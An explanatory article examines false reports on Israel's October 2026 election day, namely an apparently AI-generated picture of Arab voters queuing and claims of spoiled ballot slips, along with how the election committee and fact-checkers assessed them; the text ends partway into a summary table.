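# False reports of polling queues and ballot fraud on Israel's election day, October 2026

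## What happened on election day, and how do Israelis vote?

On 27 October 2026 Israelis elected a new Knesset, the country's 120-seat parliament, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's coalition lost its majority. False reports about the voting spread on social networks while polls were open. FakeReporter, an Israeli organisation that collects and investigates reports of false and coordinated material online, published a study of them the next day. Kahan (2026) summarised the study for the news site ynet in *תורים שלא היו, פתקים שלא הושחתו* (roughly, "Queues that weren't, slips that weren't spoiled").

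Two of the items began with Channel 14, a pro-Netanyahu television channel, and Netanyahu shared both. The first reported unusual crowding at polling stations in Arab communities. FakeReporter's researchers found that the accompanying picture was AI-generated. The second alleged damage to the ballot slips of right-wing parties. The Central Elections Committee, which runs national elections, responded that it had found no evidence of systematic damage and that staff were dealing with isolated incidents as they arose.

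Both sides were suspicious. Jaffa (2026) reported in *Three parties file complaints with Israeli election authorities over alleged ballot tampering* that Yashar, the opposition party of the former army chief Gadi Eisenkot, complained to the committee that same morning of a "systematic and deliberate attempt" to sabotage the vote, and that two smaller parties filed their own complaints. Such complaints arise from the way Israelis vote, and would be hard to make in a country where voters tick a box on a single ballot paper.

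### Casting and counting a vote

Israelis vote for parties rather than individual candidates. The whole country is one constituency, each party submits a fixed list of candidates, and the parties that win at least 3.25% of the valid votes share the seats roughly in proportion to their votes. Thirty-six lists stood in 2026. Jaffa explained that each party has its own ballot paper because there are too many lists to fit conveniently on a single ballot with boxes to mark.

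At the polling station, the voter hands an identity document to the committee, whose members find the voter's name on the register and hand over an empty envelope. The voter takes the envelope behind a screen, where a tray holds small printed slips in a separate compartment for each party. Each slip bears the party's letters. Likud, Netanyahu's party, uses *mem-het-lamed*, and Yashar uses the three letters that spell *derekh*, Hebrew for "way". The tray also holds blank slips, on which a voter may write a party's letters by hand. The voter seals one slip in the envelope, comes out and drops the envelope into the ballot box while the committee watches.

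Members of rival parties sit on these polling-station committees so that they can watch each other. When the polls close at 10pm, the committee members open the box and the envelopes, count the slips and record the totals in writing. Soldiers, prisoners, hospital staff and others who vote away from their home station use two envelopes. The outer one carries the voter's details, which officials check against the register before counting the vote, so that nobody votes twice. Officials count these "double envelopes" last. In 2026 they held about 450,000 valid votes, which is one reason the seat totals could still change for two days after the polls closed.

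A vote is invalid if the envelope is empty, if it holds slips for different parties, or if the slip carries a mark that could identify the voter. The rule about marks protects the secret ballot. Without it, someone who had sold their vote could prove how they voted by tearing or signing the slip in an agreed way. But the rule also means that a pen stroke one voter leaves on a slip in the tray can cast doubt on the vote of the next person who uses it.

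This arrangement leads to complaints because each voter spends a minute or so alone behind a screen with every party's slips. Anyone can pocket a pile, turn it face down so that the slips look blank, scribble on it or crumple it, and the committee may not notice until somebody asks for more. Piles also run out or get mixed up without anyone meaning harm. Across thousands of polling stations, some slips will go missing or get damaged at every election, so a photograph of one crumpled slip is weak evidence of a wider problem. To show systematic spoiling, a party would need to show that the same party's slips were damaged more than its rivals' at many stations.

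The count puts a rough upper limit on the harm from invalidated votes. *Final election results released* (Israel National News, 2026) gave the committee's figures of 30 October: 5,716,665 votes, of which 25,887 were invalid. That is less than 0.5%, and it covers votes that were invalid for any reason, including empty envelopes handed in as a protest. Each seat took about 45,000 votes on average, so the invalid votes nationwide amounted to less than one seat, although far fewer votes can decide the last seat. The figure leaves out voters who failed to find the right slip and gave up, or who picked another party's.

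### The committee, the parties and the result

The parties also run the Central Elections Committee. They hold seats on it according to their strength in the outgoing Knesset. A Supreme Court justice chairs the committee, and in 2026 this was Noam Sohlberg. The members were divided over the final result. Eichner (2026), in *Herzog receives official election results as Eisenkot looks set for first shot*, described a shouting match in the committee's presidium on 4 November, after which Sohlberg and the representatives of two opposition parties voted to approve the results while Likud and its ally Shas abstained. The full committee then approved them by 15 votes to 2, with 14 abstentions.

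The politicians on the committee were not neutral and had good reason to find fault with one another, which gives some weight to its findings. The same day, the committee announced that it had examined all the parties' claims of fraud and found no irregularities that affected the outcome, the Associated Press reported in *Israel’s president accepts certified election results in a blow to Netanyahu's claim* (2026). A separate inquiry into suspected foreign interference by the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, was still open.

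Eleven lists won seats.

| Bloc | Party | Leader | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netanyahu's coalition (53) | Likud | Benjamin Netanyahu | 27 |
| | United Torah Judaism | Ya'akov Asher | 7 |
| | Otzma Yehudit | Itamar Ben-Gvir | 7 |
| | Shas | Aryeh Deri | 6 |
| | Religious Zionist Party | Bezalel Smotrich | 6 |
| Eisenkot's bloc (48) | Yashar | Gadi Eisenkot | 21 |
| | Together | Naftali Bennett | 12 |
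| | The Democrats | Yair Golan | 8 |
| | Yisrael Beytenu | Avigdor Liberman | 7 |
| Arab-led parties (19) | Joint List | Yousef Jabareen | 11 |
| | Ra'am | Mansour Abbas | 8 |

Two small right-wing parties, the Reservists and Ofer Winter's People of Israel, missed the threshold of 184,947 votes. People of Israel was one of the parties that had complained about their ballot slips on election morning.

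News organisations reported this result in nearly opposite ways. *Netanyahu's Likud remains Israel's biggest party* (2026), in The Jerusalem Post, opened by reporting that Netanyahu's bloc had kept its lead, 53 seats to 48. Xinhua's *Israel officially announces election results, confirming opposition majority* (2026) counted 67 seats for the opposition and 53 for Netanyahu's bloc. Both counts are correct. They differ on whether the 19 members from Arab-led parties belong with the opposition, and much the same question had been central to the campaign. On 8 November President Isaac Herzog gave Eisenkot the first attempt at forming a government, after both Arab-led lists had recommended him.

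Turnout was high from the start. By 10am, three hours after the polls opened, 16.7% of voters had cast a ballot, according to Jaffa, compared with 15.9% at the same hour in 2022. Turnout at that hour had not been higher in any election since 1981. It reached 30% by noon and 55.7% by 4pm. The final figure was 77.9%, about seven points above 2022. With national turnout this high, a queue outside a polling station in any one town was not in itself unusual.

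### Why Arab turnout was a campaign theme

Arab citizens have usually voted at lower rates than Jewish citizens, so their turnout has more room to rise. The number of seats is fixed, so extra votes for the Joint List, an alliance of three parties that draw mainly on Arab citizens, or for Ra'am, an Islamic party, take seats from the other parties. Neither list would support Netanyahu, so these gains make it harder for a right-wing coalition to win a majority. The right has had a further reason to worry since 2021, when Ra'am joined the coalition that removed Netanyahu from office. This was the first time an independent Arab party had entered an Israeli government.

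Likud built much of its 2026 campaign on the prospect of another coalition with an Arab party. Its billboards put the words "The Right or Palestine" beside the faces of Arab politicians, and its video clips showed Jewish opposition leaders pulling off masks to reveal Arab candidates, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *As Israeli election nears, campaign turns ugly* (2026). Thair Abu Ras of the Van Leer Jerusalem Institute called this incitement intended to make any coalition with an Arab party look illegitimate. The arithmetic behind the slogan was sound enough, since Eisenkot's bloc finished 13 seats short of a majority and could find them only among the Arab-led parties or on the right, but Arab politicians objected to the treatment of their voters as a danger.

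On election day, warnings about Arab turnout became a way to get Netanyahu's supporters to vote. Cornwell (2026), in *Netanyahu warns of Arab voter surge in Israel's election*, reported for Reuters that cars with Likud flags drove through Jerusalem playing the Islamic call to prayer and urging people to vote because "Arabs are voting". Netanyahu posted repeatedly about long queues in Arab communities and warned followers of "a government of Mansour Abbas and Ahmed Tibi". Tibi is a veteran Joint List politician.

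Netanyahu had spread a similar message on the afternoon of the 2015 election, in a video warning that right-wing rule was in danger because Arab voters were going to the polls "in droves" and left-wing organisations were bringing them in buses. Likud won 30 seats, well above its final polls, though nobody can say how many of those seats the video won. Netanyahu apologised to Arab citizens some days later. A loose paraphrase of his warning, "the Arabs are flocking", became a catchphrase in Israel, and Kahan used it with the words "the AI version" to head the passage on the 2026 queue picture.

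### AI imagery earlier in the campaign

By election day, voters had seen months of AI-generated images from politicians. In July Netanyahu posted a video in which an AI-generated Eisenkot refuses a hug from a young man and embraces Mansour Abbas instead. Critics said the young man resembled Eisenkot's son, who was killed fighting in Gaza in 2023. Likud denied this but released a new version with a woman in his place, according to i24NEWS's *Netanyahu accused of mocking Eisenkot's slain son in AI-generated campaign ad* (2026). Eisenkot's mock birthday greeting to Netanyahu on 21 October featured AI-generated images of a Hamas militant and Iran's supreme leader. Four days later Netanyahu posted an Instagram image of a mushroom cloud over what looked like Tel Aviv, with a warning about Iran. The Jerusalem Post's *Benjamin Netanyahu shares AI-generated image of nuked Tel Aviv* (2026) quoted Eisenkot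 and Golan accusing him of scaremongering. In *Inside the world's first 'AI election'*, Kennedy (2026) cited an Open University of Israel analysis of more than 50,000 posts by politicians and parties, which found AI-generated material in almost 15% of them and in just under a third of Likud's. The Central Elections Committee required labels on such posts but acknowledged to Kennedy that a labelled fake can still leave a lasting impression. Most of these examples were caricature or fantasy that few viewers would have mistaken for footage, but a plausible picture of people queuing to vote, published during voting, can pass for news.

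### Channel 14 and FakeReporter

In *Hundreds of Instances of False Election Propaganda Narratives on TV Channels*, an investigation for the Israeli media-criticism site The Seventh Eye, Persico (2026) examined what broadcasters aired in June and July, before the election, and attributed more than half of the false narratives to Channel 14. Channels that do not favour Netanyahu had also aired some. This record is a good reason to check Channel 14's reports, but it does not show whether any particular report is false.

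FakeReporter has a political background too. Achiya Schatz and a few friends started it in 2020. According to the New Israel Fund's *Learnings from our event with Fake Reporter*, a far-right mob's attack at a live-streamed protest prompted them to act. The police asked for hard drives although the footage was publicly available online, and Schatz concluded that the police could not cope with digital threats. The project began as a joint venture of three groups that the fund supported, and became a separate charity with seed money from the fund. The New Israel Fund finances liberal and left-leaning organisations, and Israeli right-wing politicians have attacked it for years. Before the war that began in 2023, FakeReporter mostly helped people who were harassed online for speaking out against corruption, according to Michigan Public's *Is it true or not?* (2023).

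People on the Israeli right therefore have reason to distrust the group. In its favour, FakeReporter does not claim to belong to any political camp, and it has worked a good deal on foreign operations that no Israeli party would defend. In 2021 it exposed Iranian agents in online groups that Israeli activists used, and before the 2026 vote its chief executive, Nir Rozen, warned of foreign-run pages posing as supporters of various Israeli politicians, according to All Israel News' *Watchdog warns foreign-run social media accounts seek to influence Israeli election*.

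FakeReporter works fairly openly. Members of the public submit suspicious posts through an online platform, and staff and volunteers sort and investigate them. Allyn (2023), in *Thousands of FakeReporter volunteers sort through disinformation on social media*, put the number of volunteers in the thousands. The method is good at finding false posts but poor at measuring how common they are, because the submissions depend on who is looking and what they find suspicious. A count of FakeReporter's findings by political camp would have the same bias, but a finding about a single picture need not, because other people can examine the picture.

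## Was the picture of Arab voters queuing real?

The picture Netanyahu shared from Channel 14 was very probably not a photograph. FakeReporter concluded that an AI image generator had made it, and the BBC also found that he had used fake pictures to warn about Arab voters. But long queues did form in Arab towns that day. Netanyahu may also have posted a second, older picture that some accounts confused with the first.

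### What Netanyahu posted

Channel 14 ran its report of "unusual crowding at polling stations in the Arab sector" with a picture that appeared to show a large crowd of voters at a polling station in Sakhnin, an Arab town in the Galilee. Netanyahu shared the report on X, where the post drew more than two million views, according to Kahan.

Anadolu, the Turkish state news agency, gave a different account of the caption. According to EconoTimes' *Joint List Says Netanyahu Used AI-Generated Image to Portray Arab Turnout* (2026), Anadolu wrote that Netanyahu had placed the crowded polling station in Rahat and had called on his followers to vote Likud. He made the same appeal in another post, which Kahan reproduced, though it is unclear whether that post carried the picture. It began "This is an emergency call!" Netanyahu wrote that Arab turnout was higher than usual and right-wing turnout low,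 and told supporters that they must not stay at home.

Netanyahu also shared a photograph of Ahmed Tibi standing beside a bus, and linked the bus to transporting voters. Nobody disputed that the photograph was real. Tibi had posted it himself some days earlier, so it could not show anyone travelling to vote on 27 October. Software that detects AI-generated images would not have flagged it.

### One picture or two?

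Sakhnin and Rahat are hard to mix up, since Rahat is a Bedouin city in the Negev desert, about 170 kilometres south of Sakhnin. Accounts of the scene also differ. Cornwell described an image that Netanyahu said showed Arabs waiting to vote, including women in niqabs, veils that leave only the eyes uncovered. Mendel (2026) wrote in *Bibi’s last card was fear*, a personal blog post, that Netanyahu had repeatedly shared an image of women with covered faces at a polling station. Under one of these posts, Mendel saw a Community Note, a correction that X users write and rate, saying the picture did not come from this election. That correction would be odd for an AI-generated image, which does not come from any election.

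The BBC's finding reached Arabic readers through Sky News Arabia's *نتنياهو يستخدم "صورا مزيفة" للتحذير من إقبال الناخبين العرب* (2026; roughly, "Netanyahu uses 'fake pictures' to warn of Arab voter turnout"). Sky News Arabia tagged the story with Sakhnin. The headline says "pictures", but the page's address uses the singular, so the plural may not mean there was more than one.

| Account | Place | Scene | Verdict reported |
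|---|---|---|---|
| Kahan, on FakeReporter's study | Sakhnin | Mass of voters at a polling station | Made with an AI image generator |
| EconoTimes, from Anadolu | Rahat | Crowd outside a polling station | AI-generated, according to the Joint List |
| Cornwell, for Reuters | Not given | Arabs waiting to vote, some women in niqabs | None |
| Mendel | Not given | Women with covered faces at a polling station | Not from this election, according to a Community Note |
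| Sky News Arabia, on the BBC's investigation | Sakhnin (tag) | Not described | Fake |

The details fit two pictures somewhat better than one. Channel 14 would have published an AI-generated image of a crowd and said it showed Sakhnin, while Netanyahu would have separately posted an old photograph of veiled women and said it showed Rahat. This would explain the two towns and the wording of the Community Note. It would also mean that either the Joint List mistook an old photograph for an AI-generated one or Anadolu attached the alliance's accusation to the wrong picture.

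But there may have been only one picture. Netanyahu or Anadolu could have got the town wrong, and whoever wrote the note may have meant only that the scene was not genuine. These descriptions have too little detail to settle the question without comparing the posts themselves. It is therefore safe to apply FakeReporter's verdict only to the picture it examined, the one with the Sakhnin caption.

### How can anyone tell?

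Kahan gave the researchers' verdict, "entirely fake", but not their reasons. Sky News Arabia's summary does not give the BBC's method either. "Fake" could also describe an old photograph with a new caption, so the BBC's finding is good evidence that Netanyahu's posts misled people but weaker evidence that AI produced the picture. Sky News Arabia's story seems to have appeared on 29 October, the day after FakeReporter published. If the BBC relied on FakeReporter's work, the two findings together are little stronger as evidence than one alone.

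Without the reasons, the best one can do is ask how far the usual checks could have got with a picture of this kind.

Fact-checkers usually begin by looking for the picture's history. A reverse image search compares a picture with copies already online and may reveal an earlier date, a photographer's name or a different caption. In June 2025 Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, examined an image that supposedly showed Tel Aviv during the war between Israel and Iran. It found no earlier copy, no credit to another source and no credible news outlet that had published it.

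This check works very well against recycled photographs, because a single copy from an earlier year proves the caption false. It could quickly show whether the picture of veiled women was old. It would find no earlier copy of an AI-generated image, but the same is true of a genuine photograph that a passer-by took that morning. Finding no match is stronger evidence of a fake when the picture shows a big crowd at a polling station on election day, because many people there would have had phones and some would probably have photographed the same queue from another angle.

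Checkers also look for mistakes in the image. In *Image of Benjamin Netanyahu in hospital is likely AI generated*, the charity Full Fact pointed to a left ear that did not match Netanyahu's in real photographs, and to faces that looked too smooth and glossy. These clues would help little with a picture of a queue, because faces in a crowd are small, a niqab covers the ears and most of the face, and there is no known individual to compare them with. A researcher would have to look instead at hands, places where one body runs into the next, and the Hebrew and Arabic lettering on signs. Such mistakes have become rarer as generators have improved, so their absence is weak evidence that an image is real. Heavy compression can also smear a real photograph until it looks artificial.

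Polling stations have known addresses, and many are in schools, so a researcher can also check the location by comparing the gate, windows and skyline in the picture with street-level imagery, or by asking somebody who lives nearby. If no polling station in Sakhnin looks like the one in the picture, the caption is false, whether the image is a photograph or AI-generated. A match is weaker evidence that the picture is real, because a generator can start from a photograph of a real building and add a crowd to it.

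Some companies put an invisible watermark in the images their models produce. Google's version, SynthID, makes tiny changes to the pixels that Google's software can detect. Finding a watermark is strong evidence that an AI tool was involved, but the tool may have only edited a real photograph. Failing to find one is only weak evidence that an image is real, because many generators add no watermark, and repeated cropping, resizing and compression may damage one that was there. Labels stored in the file's metadata are even easier to lose, since a screenshot removes them.

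Developers train detection software on large collections of photographs and AI-generated images until it can estimate the probability that a new picture is AI-generated. It tends to do worse on images from generators that were not in its training data and on copies that have passed through several apps. Even when a detector is good, many of its alarms are false if most of the pictures it checks are real. Suppose it catches 95% of AI-generated images and wrongly flags 5% of photographs. If 50 of 1,000 pictures were AI-generated, it would flag about 48 of them and about 48 photographs, so half its alarms would be wrong. An alarm is more likely to be right about a picture that people already have reason to doubt, but a detector's score alone would still be a poor basis for calling that picture "entirely fake".

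FakeReporter's finding is nonetheless a specific claim that would be easy to refute if it were wrong, not just an opinion about how the picture looks. Channel 14 could name the photographer or produce the original file, and anyone who had stood in the queue could supply another picture of it. The finding would be stronger if the researchers showed how they reached it, particularly for readers who distrust the group.

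### The queues that did form

Sami Abu Shehadeh, who leads the Arab party Balad, welcomed the long lines. He wrote on X that they should bring "pride and joy to anyone who believed in democracy", Cornwell reported, and accused Netanyahu and Itamar Ben-Gvir of incitement for treating them as a threat. He had no interest in helping Likud's campaign, so his post is reasonable evidence that Channel 14 was right about crowding in at least some places. It does not show that the crowding was unusual, or that there was a queue at the station in the picture.

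Real photographs of Arab citizens voting were also available. Middle East Monitor's *Arab alliance accuses Netanyahu of using fake image to exaggerate voter turnout* (2026) included one that Adri Salido took for Anadolu at a polling station in Nazareth that day. It shows people casting their ballots, which is less alarming than a crowd at the gate.

Even a genuine picture of a queue would have been poor evidence about turnout. A line grows when people arrive faster than the polling-station committee can deal with them, which may mean that many people are voting, that they all came after work, or that the committee is slow. Tibi gave a better description in a video that day, saying that turnout in Arab towns was higher than in the past but still well below that in Jewish towns.

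### The Joint List's accusation

The Joint List accused Netanyahu of using a fabricated image. Middle East Monitor had reported the accusation by 4.47pm Israeli time, more than five hours before the polls closed. The alliance complained that the picture might frighten right-wing voters into turning out. It also argued, according to EconoTimes, that the image could make Arab participation look high enough to discourage some people from voting. Haberler's *Ortak Liste, Netanyahu'yu yapay zekayla üretilmiş sahte görsel paylaşmakla suçladı* (2026), a Turkish report, said the alliance accused him of trying to mislead Arab voters.

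That worry is plausible, since Joint List supporters who thought Arab turnout was already high might not bother to vote. But the claim is about motive as well as effect, and Netanyahu's own words were aimed at Likud voters. Both sides were also trying to bring out their supporters, so it suited Netanyahu for Arab turnout to look alarmingly high and Tibi to stress how far it still had to rise. The Joint List's interest is a reason to base the case against the picture on FakeReporter's examination rather than the alliance's word.

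It is not yet known whether Netanyahu, Likud or Channel 14 answered the accusation, corrected the report or deleted a post. Netanyahu did keep posting on the theme. The post that Mendel linked, which has the Community Note, went up at about 6.06pm in Israel, more than an hour after Middle East Monitor's story. That time comes from the post's identification number, in which X encodes the time of publication. If there was only one picture, Netanyahu was still circulating it after the press had reported that it might be fake.

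By then the argument had moved from queues to the legitimacy of the election. Netanyahu said of Arabs and the left that "they're trying to steal election", in the wording of The Times of Israel's *Turnout hits historic high as Israel votes* (2026). Eisenkot accused him of trying to "lay groundwork" for contesting the result.

Eisenkot's party, Yashar, also complained about queues, alleging that lines in its strongholds were being made longer to suppress its vote. The allegation should count as unproven. On a day of record turnout, a genuine photograph of a long line in a Yashar stronghold would not be enough to prove it. The party would need to show that voters there waited longer than voters elsewhere, that the difference was not just the result of more people arriving, and that somebody had slowed the line on purpose. It is unclear what evidence Yashar offered. The Times of Israel reported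 that the Central Elections Committee rejected several claims of foul play that day, but it is unclear whether this was one of them.

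## Were ballot slips spoiled, stolen or tampered with?

Some slips probably went missing or got damaged on election day, and a few people may have tampered with them on purpose, but no party has shown large-scale tampering. Six parties, including Likud and its main rival, complained about slips or envelopes. Around midday the Central Elections Committee said it had seen no signs of systematic spoiling, and its review after the vote found no irregularities that changed the result. Most individual incidents still lack a public explanation.

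### The morning's complaints

Talk of sabotage began before the polls opened. Netanyahu warned of an "ugly trick", according to Maariv's *נתניהו מזהיר מ"תרגיל מכוער"* (2026; roughly, "Netanyahu warns of an 'ugly trick'"). The article also reported the committee's advice on avoiding an invalid vote, including what not to write on a slip and how many slips an envelope may contain.

Yisrael Beytenu made one of the few complaints that named a polling station. At 9.15am, Israel National News' *Suspected election irregularities in Kiryat Ono* (2026) reported the party's claim that station 45, at 10 Gamla Street in Kiryat Ono, had lacked the party's slips since opening. The committee replied that the station did have them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Bennett’s party alleges Likud used Elector app at polling stations*. Both statements could be true if the slips reached the tray late, or were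 in the building but not behind the screen. The party had no evidence that anyone had removed them.

Yisrael Beytenu also said one of its voters had received a partly opened envelope with a Likud slip already inside. According to Jaffa, the party claimed election staff had noted this in the official record. Such a note would be better evidence than a party's press statement, because rival parties' members on the station's committee can object to what their colleagues write. At 10.44am, Walla's local news site for the south carried a headline about an open envelope with a slip inside at a polling station in Beersheba. This may be the same case, but nothing confirms it.

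A voter who missed the Likud slip and added one for Yisrael Beytenu would have cast an invalid vote. Sabotage is possible but would be slow, because somebody would have to plant a slip in each envelope. An earlier voter may instead have changed their mind and handed back the envelope with the slip still inside, and staff then returned it to the pile.

People of Israel said its slips were missing from some stations and that at others, both military and civilian, somebody had turned them over so that they looked blank. It also alleged that a voter at one station had "attempted to remove" all its slips. The party did not identify these stations in the statements that Jaffa and The Jerusalem Post reported, so outsiders could not check the claims. A clerk who refills a tray carelessly can also leave slips upside down, so an upside-down pile does not show that somebody meant to hide it.

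Yashar, Eisenkot's party, made the most sweeping allegation, saying that its slips had been deliberately removed, damaged or turned over. "Anyone who tries to steal ballot slips is trying to steal the election," a spokesperson said. The party asked the committee to inspect the trays often and replace missing slips at once, according to The Yeshiva World's *BALLOT TAMPERING ALLEGATIONS*. Those requests were reasonable whatever the cause. But Yashar cited the "large number" of incidents as evidence of a plan, and the reports of its complaint give neither the number nor a list of stations.

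The Reservists, led by Yoaz Hendel and Yaron Zelekha, complained that their slips were missing from some stations and marked with ink at others. Hendel blamed Likud and said the damage followed a misinformation campaign against his party. This suggests a motive at most, and does not connect Likud to any marked slip. In Bnei Brak, a largely ultra-Orthodox city, the slips of Motti Leitner's Haredi Public Party were reportedly missing from one station, though The Yeshiva World called the circumstances unclear.

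### The crumpled slip

Channel 14 reported that somebody was spoiling the slips of right-wing parties. According to Kahan, Netanyahu shared the report with a picture of a crumpled slip and asked the public to check that their slips were in order. FakeReporter included the post in its study of false material, where it was among the more widely viewed items.

Kahan called the Sakhnin queue picture AI-generated but did not say the same of this one, and there is no particular reason to doubt that it is a photograph. But even a real photograph would show only that one slip was crumpled, not where it happened, who did it or whether other slips in the tray were crumpled too.

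Right-wing parties had complained that morning. People of Israel and the Reservists are both on the right, and Yisrael Beytenu is a nationalist party, although it belonged to Eisenkot's bloc. It is unclear whether Channel 14 relied on any of their complaints. If it did, its reference to "right-wing parties" left out that Yashar was making much the same complaint, and that the only one of these right-wing parties known to have named a culprit blamed Likud.

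Netanyahu's advice to check the slips was sensible, and the committee gave similar advice a few hours later. But when a prime minister asks a large audience to look for damaged slips, people will report more of them even if no more are damaged than at any other election. A rise in reported damage after the post would therefore be poor evidence that the report was right.

### What the committee denied

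In a ynet news brief at 12.24pm, Ettinger (2026) quoted the committee's reply that "as of now" there were no indications of systematic spoiling of slips. The committee added that it dealt immediately with every isolated case reported to it, and asked the public to rely only on its official channels.

This denial was narrower than some readers may have thought. The committee denied that there was organised damage to the slips of "various parties" around the country, which answered Yashar's allegation as well as Channel 14's. By promising to deal with isolated cases, it accepted that there might be some, but it did not say how many it had confirmed. It also spoke of spoiling, which does not obviously include stealing slips or turning them over.

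The committee also limited its statement to "as of now". The polls had been open for less than five and a half hours, and roughly six in ten of the day's votes had yet to be cast. The committee could report only what had reached it by then, since it could not have checked every tray at 12,018 stations.

Later versions of the statement were stronger. The headline on Ettinger's brief left out the word "systematic" and said there were no indications of spoiling. Kahan wrote the next day that a "comprehensive examination" had found no evidence of systematic spoiling, and the article's headline referred to slips that were not spoiled. The committee had not claimed that its examination was comprehensive or that no slips were spoiled. On the afternoon of 27 October, Channel 14's report could fairly be called unsupported as a claim about a nationwide pattern, but no one had yet done enough checking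 to call it false.

The committee drew the same distinction when Together, Naftali Bennett's party, complained that Likud representatives were using an app to track voters inside polling stations. It called the general claim false but acknowledged one isolated report from Moshav Yarhiv, where a member of the polling-station committee had taken photographs and stopped after staff explained the rules. Together then filed a second complaint about a different village. The committee gave no comparable detail about any damaged slip.

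### What happens to the vote?

A Yashar voter who finds a pen stroke across the top slip in the party's compartment can take the next slip in the pile. If they are all marked, the committee advised asking the polling clerk for a proper one, as Israel National News' *Elections Committee clarifies* (2026) reported on the afternoon of election day. The vote is safe once the voter seals a clean slip in the envelope.

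If the compartment is empty, the voter can tell the staff and ask for more slips. A nationwide shortage was unlikely, since the committee had ordered 11.5 million slips for each list, according to Kikar HaShabbat's *מבצע ענק* (2026) (roughly, "Giant operation"), and Israel had about 7.3 million eligible voters. The voter can also take a blank slip and write the party's letters on it in blue ink. But someone who mistakes a turned-over slip for a blank one and writes another party's letters on it will hand in a slip with two parties' letters, one on each side, and officials may reject it.

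The risk is greatest when the voter does not notice the pen stroke. The marked slip goes into the box, and after 10pm the polling-station committee has to decide whether to count it. On election evening the Central Elections Committee told staff to count a defective slip if they could clearly identify the voter's choice. "The general rule is to allow the voter's ballot to be included," it said (Baruch, 2026, *Central Elections Committee*). A longer Hebrew report by Baruch said staff might accept defects such as a tiny hole, dirt or a printing flaw, provided nobody could use them to identify the voter.

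A crumpled slip with legible letters would probably pass this test. A pen mark is harder to judge because it could identify the voter. Ink is therefore a more effective way to spoil someone else's vote than crumpling, and the Reservists' complaint described more serious damage than Netanyahu's picture showed.

In most cases, then, the vote still counts if the voter notices the problem and speaks up. Some people won't, perhaps because they are in a hurry, embarrassed to come out from behind the screen, or unaware that they can ask for another slip. Nobody knows how many votes the parties lost this way.

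### How many cases would show a pattern?

If mishaps left a party's slips missing, torn or upside down at a hypothetical 1% of stations, about 120 stations would be affected in a day. The "large number of incidents" that worried Yashar was therefore not enough by itself to show tampering.

A comparison with rival parties is more informative, but only if there are enough well-documented cases. Suppose two parties have similar support, so that voters handle their slips about equally often, and inspectors find damage to one party's slips or the other's at ten stations. If the damage is random, a split of seven to three or worse will occur about one time in three. At 100 stations, a split of 65 to 35 or worse would occur by chance less than once in 250 times.

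Those cases would also have to come from a search that checked every party's slips equally. A party with more observers will find more damage to its own slips, and its supporters are unlikely to report damage to anyone else's. Random checks of every party's tray would avoid this problem. The records of the election-integrity inspectors whom the committee placed at every regular station might also avoid it, if the inspectors looked at all the slips.

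For a party to lose an average seat, someone would have to destroy about 45,000 of its votes, which is nearly four at every station in the country or 45 at each of 1,000 stations. Fewer votes than that were invalid nationwide, though hidden or stolen slips could have done harm that isn't counted in the invalid votes.

### Envelopes and arrests

In the afternoon Likud added its own complaints about polling stations in Arab communities. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Likud submits 775 complaints to CEC regarding alleged fraud*, the party said it had received 620 reports through a network of more than 1,500 representatives. Only 66 of the reports, about one in nine, concerned slips or envelopes.

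Likud described two of these cases. In Fassuta, ten sealed envelopes had allegedly gone missing. In Jadeidi-Makr, the number of envelopes differed by 11 from the number of voters on record. These claims are more specific than Yashar's, and officials could check them against the stations' records. In Jadeidi-Makr, too many envelopes would suggest that somebody had put extra votes in the box, while too few could mean that some voters had left without voting or that staff had ticked off the wrong names.

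Missing envelopes can also be a sign of vote-buying. In chain voting, a buyer gets an official envelope, puts a slip in it and gives it to a voter. The voter drops it in the box and brings out the empty envelope received from the staff, which the buyer fills for the next voter. One stolen envelope is enough to start the scheme, so even a small loss deserves an explanation. But ten missing envelopes do not show that chain voting took place, and Likud is not known to have offered evidence of it in either town.

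The best-known arrests of the day also involved slips, though undamaged ones. Police arrested three people in the Negev with envelopes of cash and slips for Ra'am, according to *הערבים נוהרים לקלפיות גרסת 2026* (2026), a running election-day log on the Israeli news site המקום הכי חם בגיהנום ("The Hottest Place in Hell"). This looked like vote-buying, but two days later Tamari and Turgeman (2026) reported in ynet that police expected to close the case against the Ra'am activists they had arrested.

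On 15 November ynet reported that a television investigation had found that police raided the activists without a warrant and learned nothing from questioning them. Investigators were checking whether somebody had planted the tip, which had come through Netanyahu's chief of staff. The prime minister's office said that he had only put a man with information in touch with the police. The next day the police commissioner ordered a review of the arrests, according to Israel National News' *What led to the Election Day arrests?* (2026). The episode therefore does not support the claims about spoiled slips, and it leaves little basis for suspecting vote-buying.

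The Russian-language site Israelinfo reported on 29 October that, according to the police, there had been very few incidents compared with earlier elections. The police were responding to Likud's allegation of mass fraud in Arab communities, not reporting findings about each party's slips. It is unclear whether they opened a file on any stolen or damaged slips.

### The six-day review

The committee started checking the results the day after the vote. About 250 government lawyers worked in shifts alongside its staff until 3 November. According to Israel National News' *Election results upheld after unprecedented review* (2026), they examined the written records of 9,069 polling stations, about three-quarters of the regular ones, up from 5,100 after the 2022 election.

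Parties had sent 2,452 complaints and queries about 1,350 stations, and members of the public had sent 1,239 about 750 stations. The committee said it had examined all these complaints and queries. Ettinger added that the 9,069 stations included every one they mentioned. Even if no station was mentioned by both parties and the public, officials must also have looked at nearly 7,000 others. They chose these using a mix of random sampling, reports made on election day and statistical tests for unusual results.

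This is much better evidence than the midday statement, because the officials had the finished records and did not rely only on parties to tell them where to look. If someone had spoiled thousands of one party's slips, the totals should have shown either a rise in invalid votes or an unexpected fall in that party's share at many stations. The committee found no evidence of irregularities that harmed the integrity of the election or changed its outcome.

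The review was less suited to detecting small incidents. The lawyers checked voting materials in depth at only 350 stations, examining the slips and voter registers where necessary. At least 1,000 of the stations that parties had complained about did not get such a check. A tray that was empty for 20 minutes, or a pile that lay face down until somebody noticed, would hardly affect the totals and would appear in the written record only if staff had noted it.

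The figures also cover regular polling stations. Soldiers vote in double envelopes, and many had voted at mobile stations in the week before election day, so People of Israel's complaint about military stations probably fell outside the 9,069. The committee may have examined that complaint separately.

Officials corrected some results from the official records and voting materials where necessary, according to Dean Livne, the committee's acting director-general. It is unclear how many of these corrections followed complaints about slips or envelopes, or whether the committee annulled the vote at any station. Israel National News' Hebrew edition put "the suspicions were refuted" in its headline, which went further than the committee had, since a review that finds no sign of a plot may not establish what happened to each missing pile of slips.

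When the full committee approved the results, Baruch said the courts would hear any appeals. Walla reported that Otzma Yehudit, Itamar Ben-Gvir's far-right party, voted against approval. It is unclear whether anyone went to court over the ballot slips.

### Which allegations held up?

| Allegation | Made by | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
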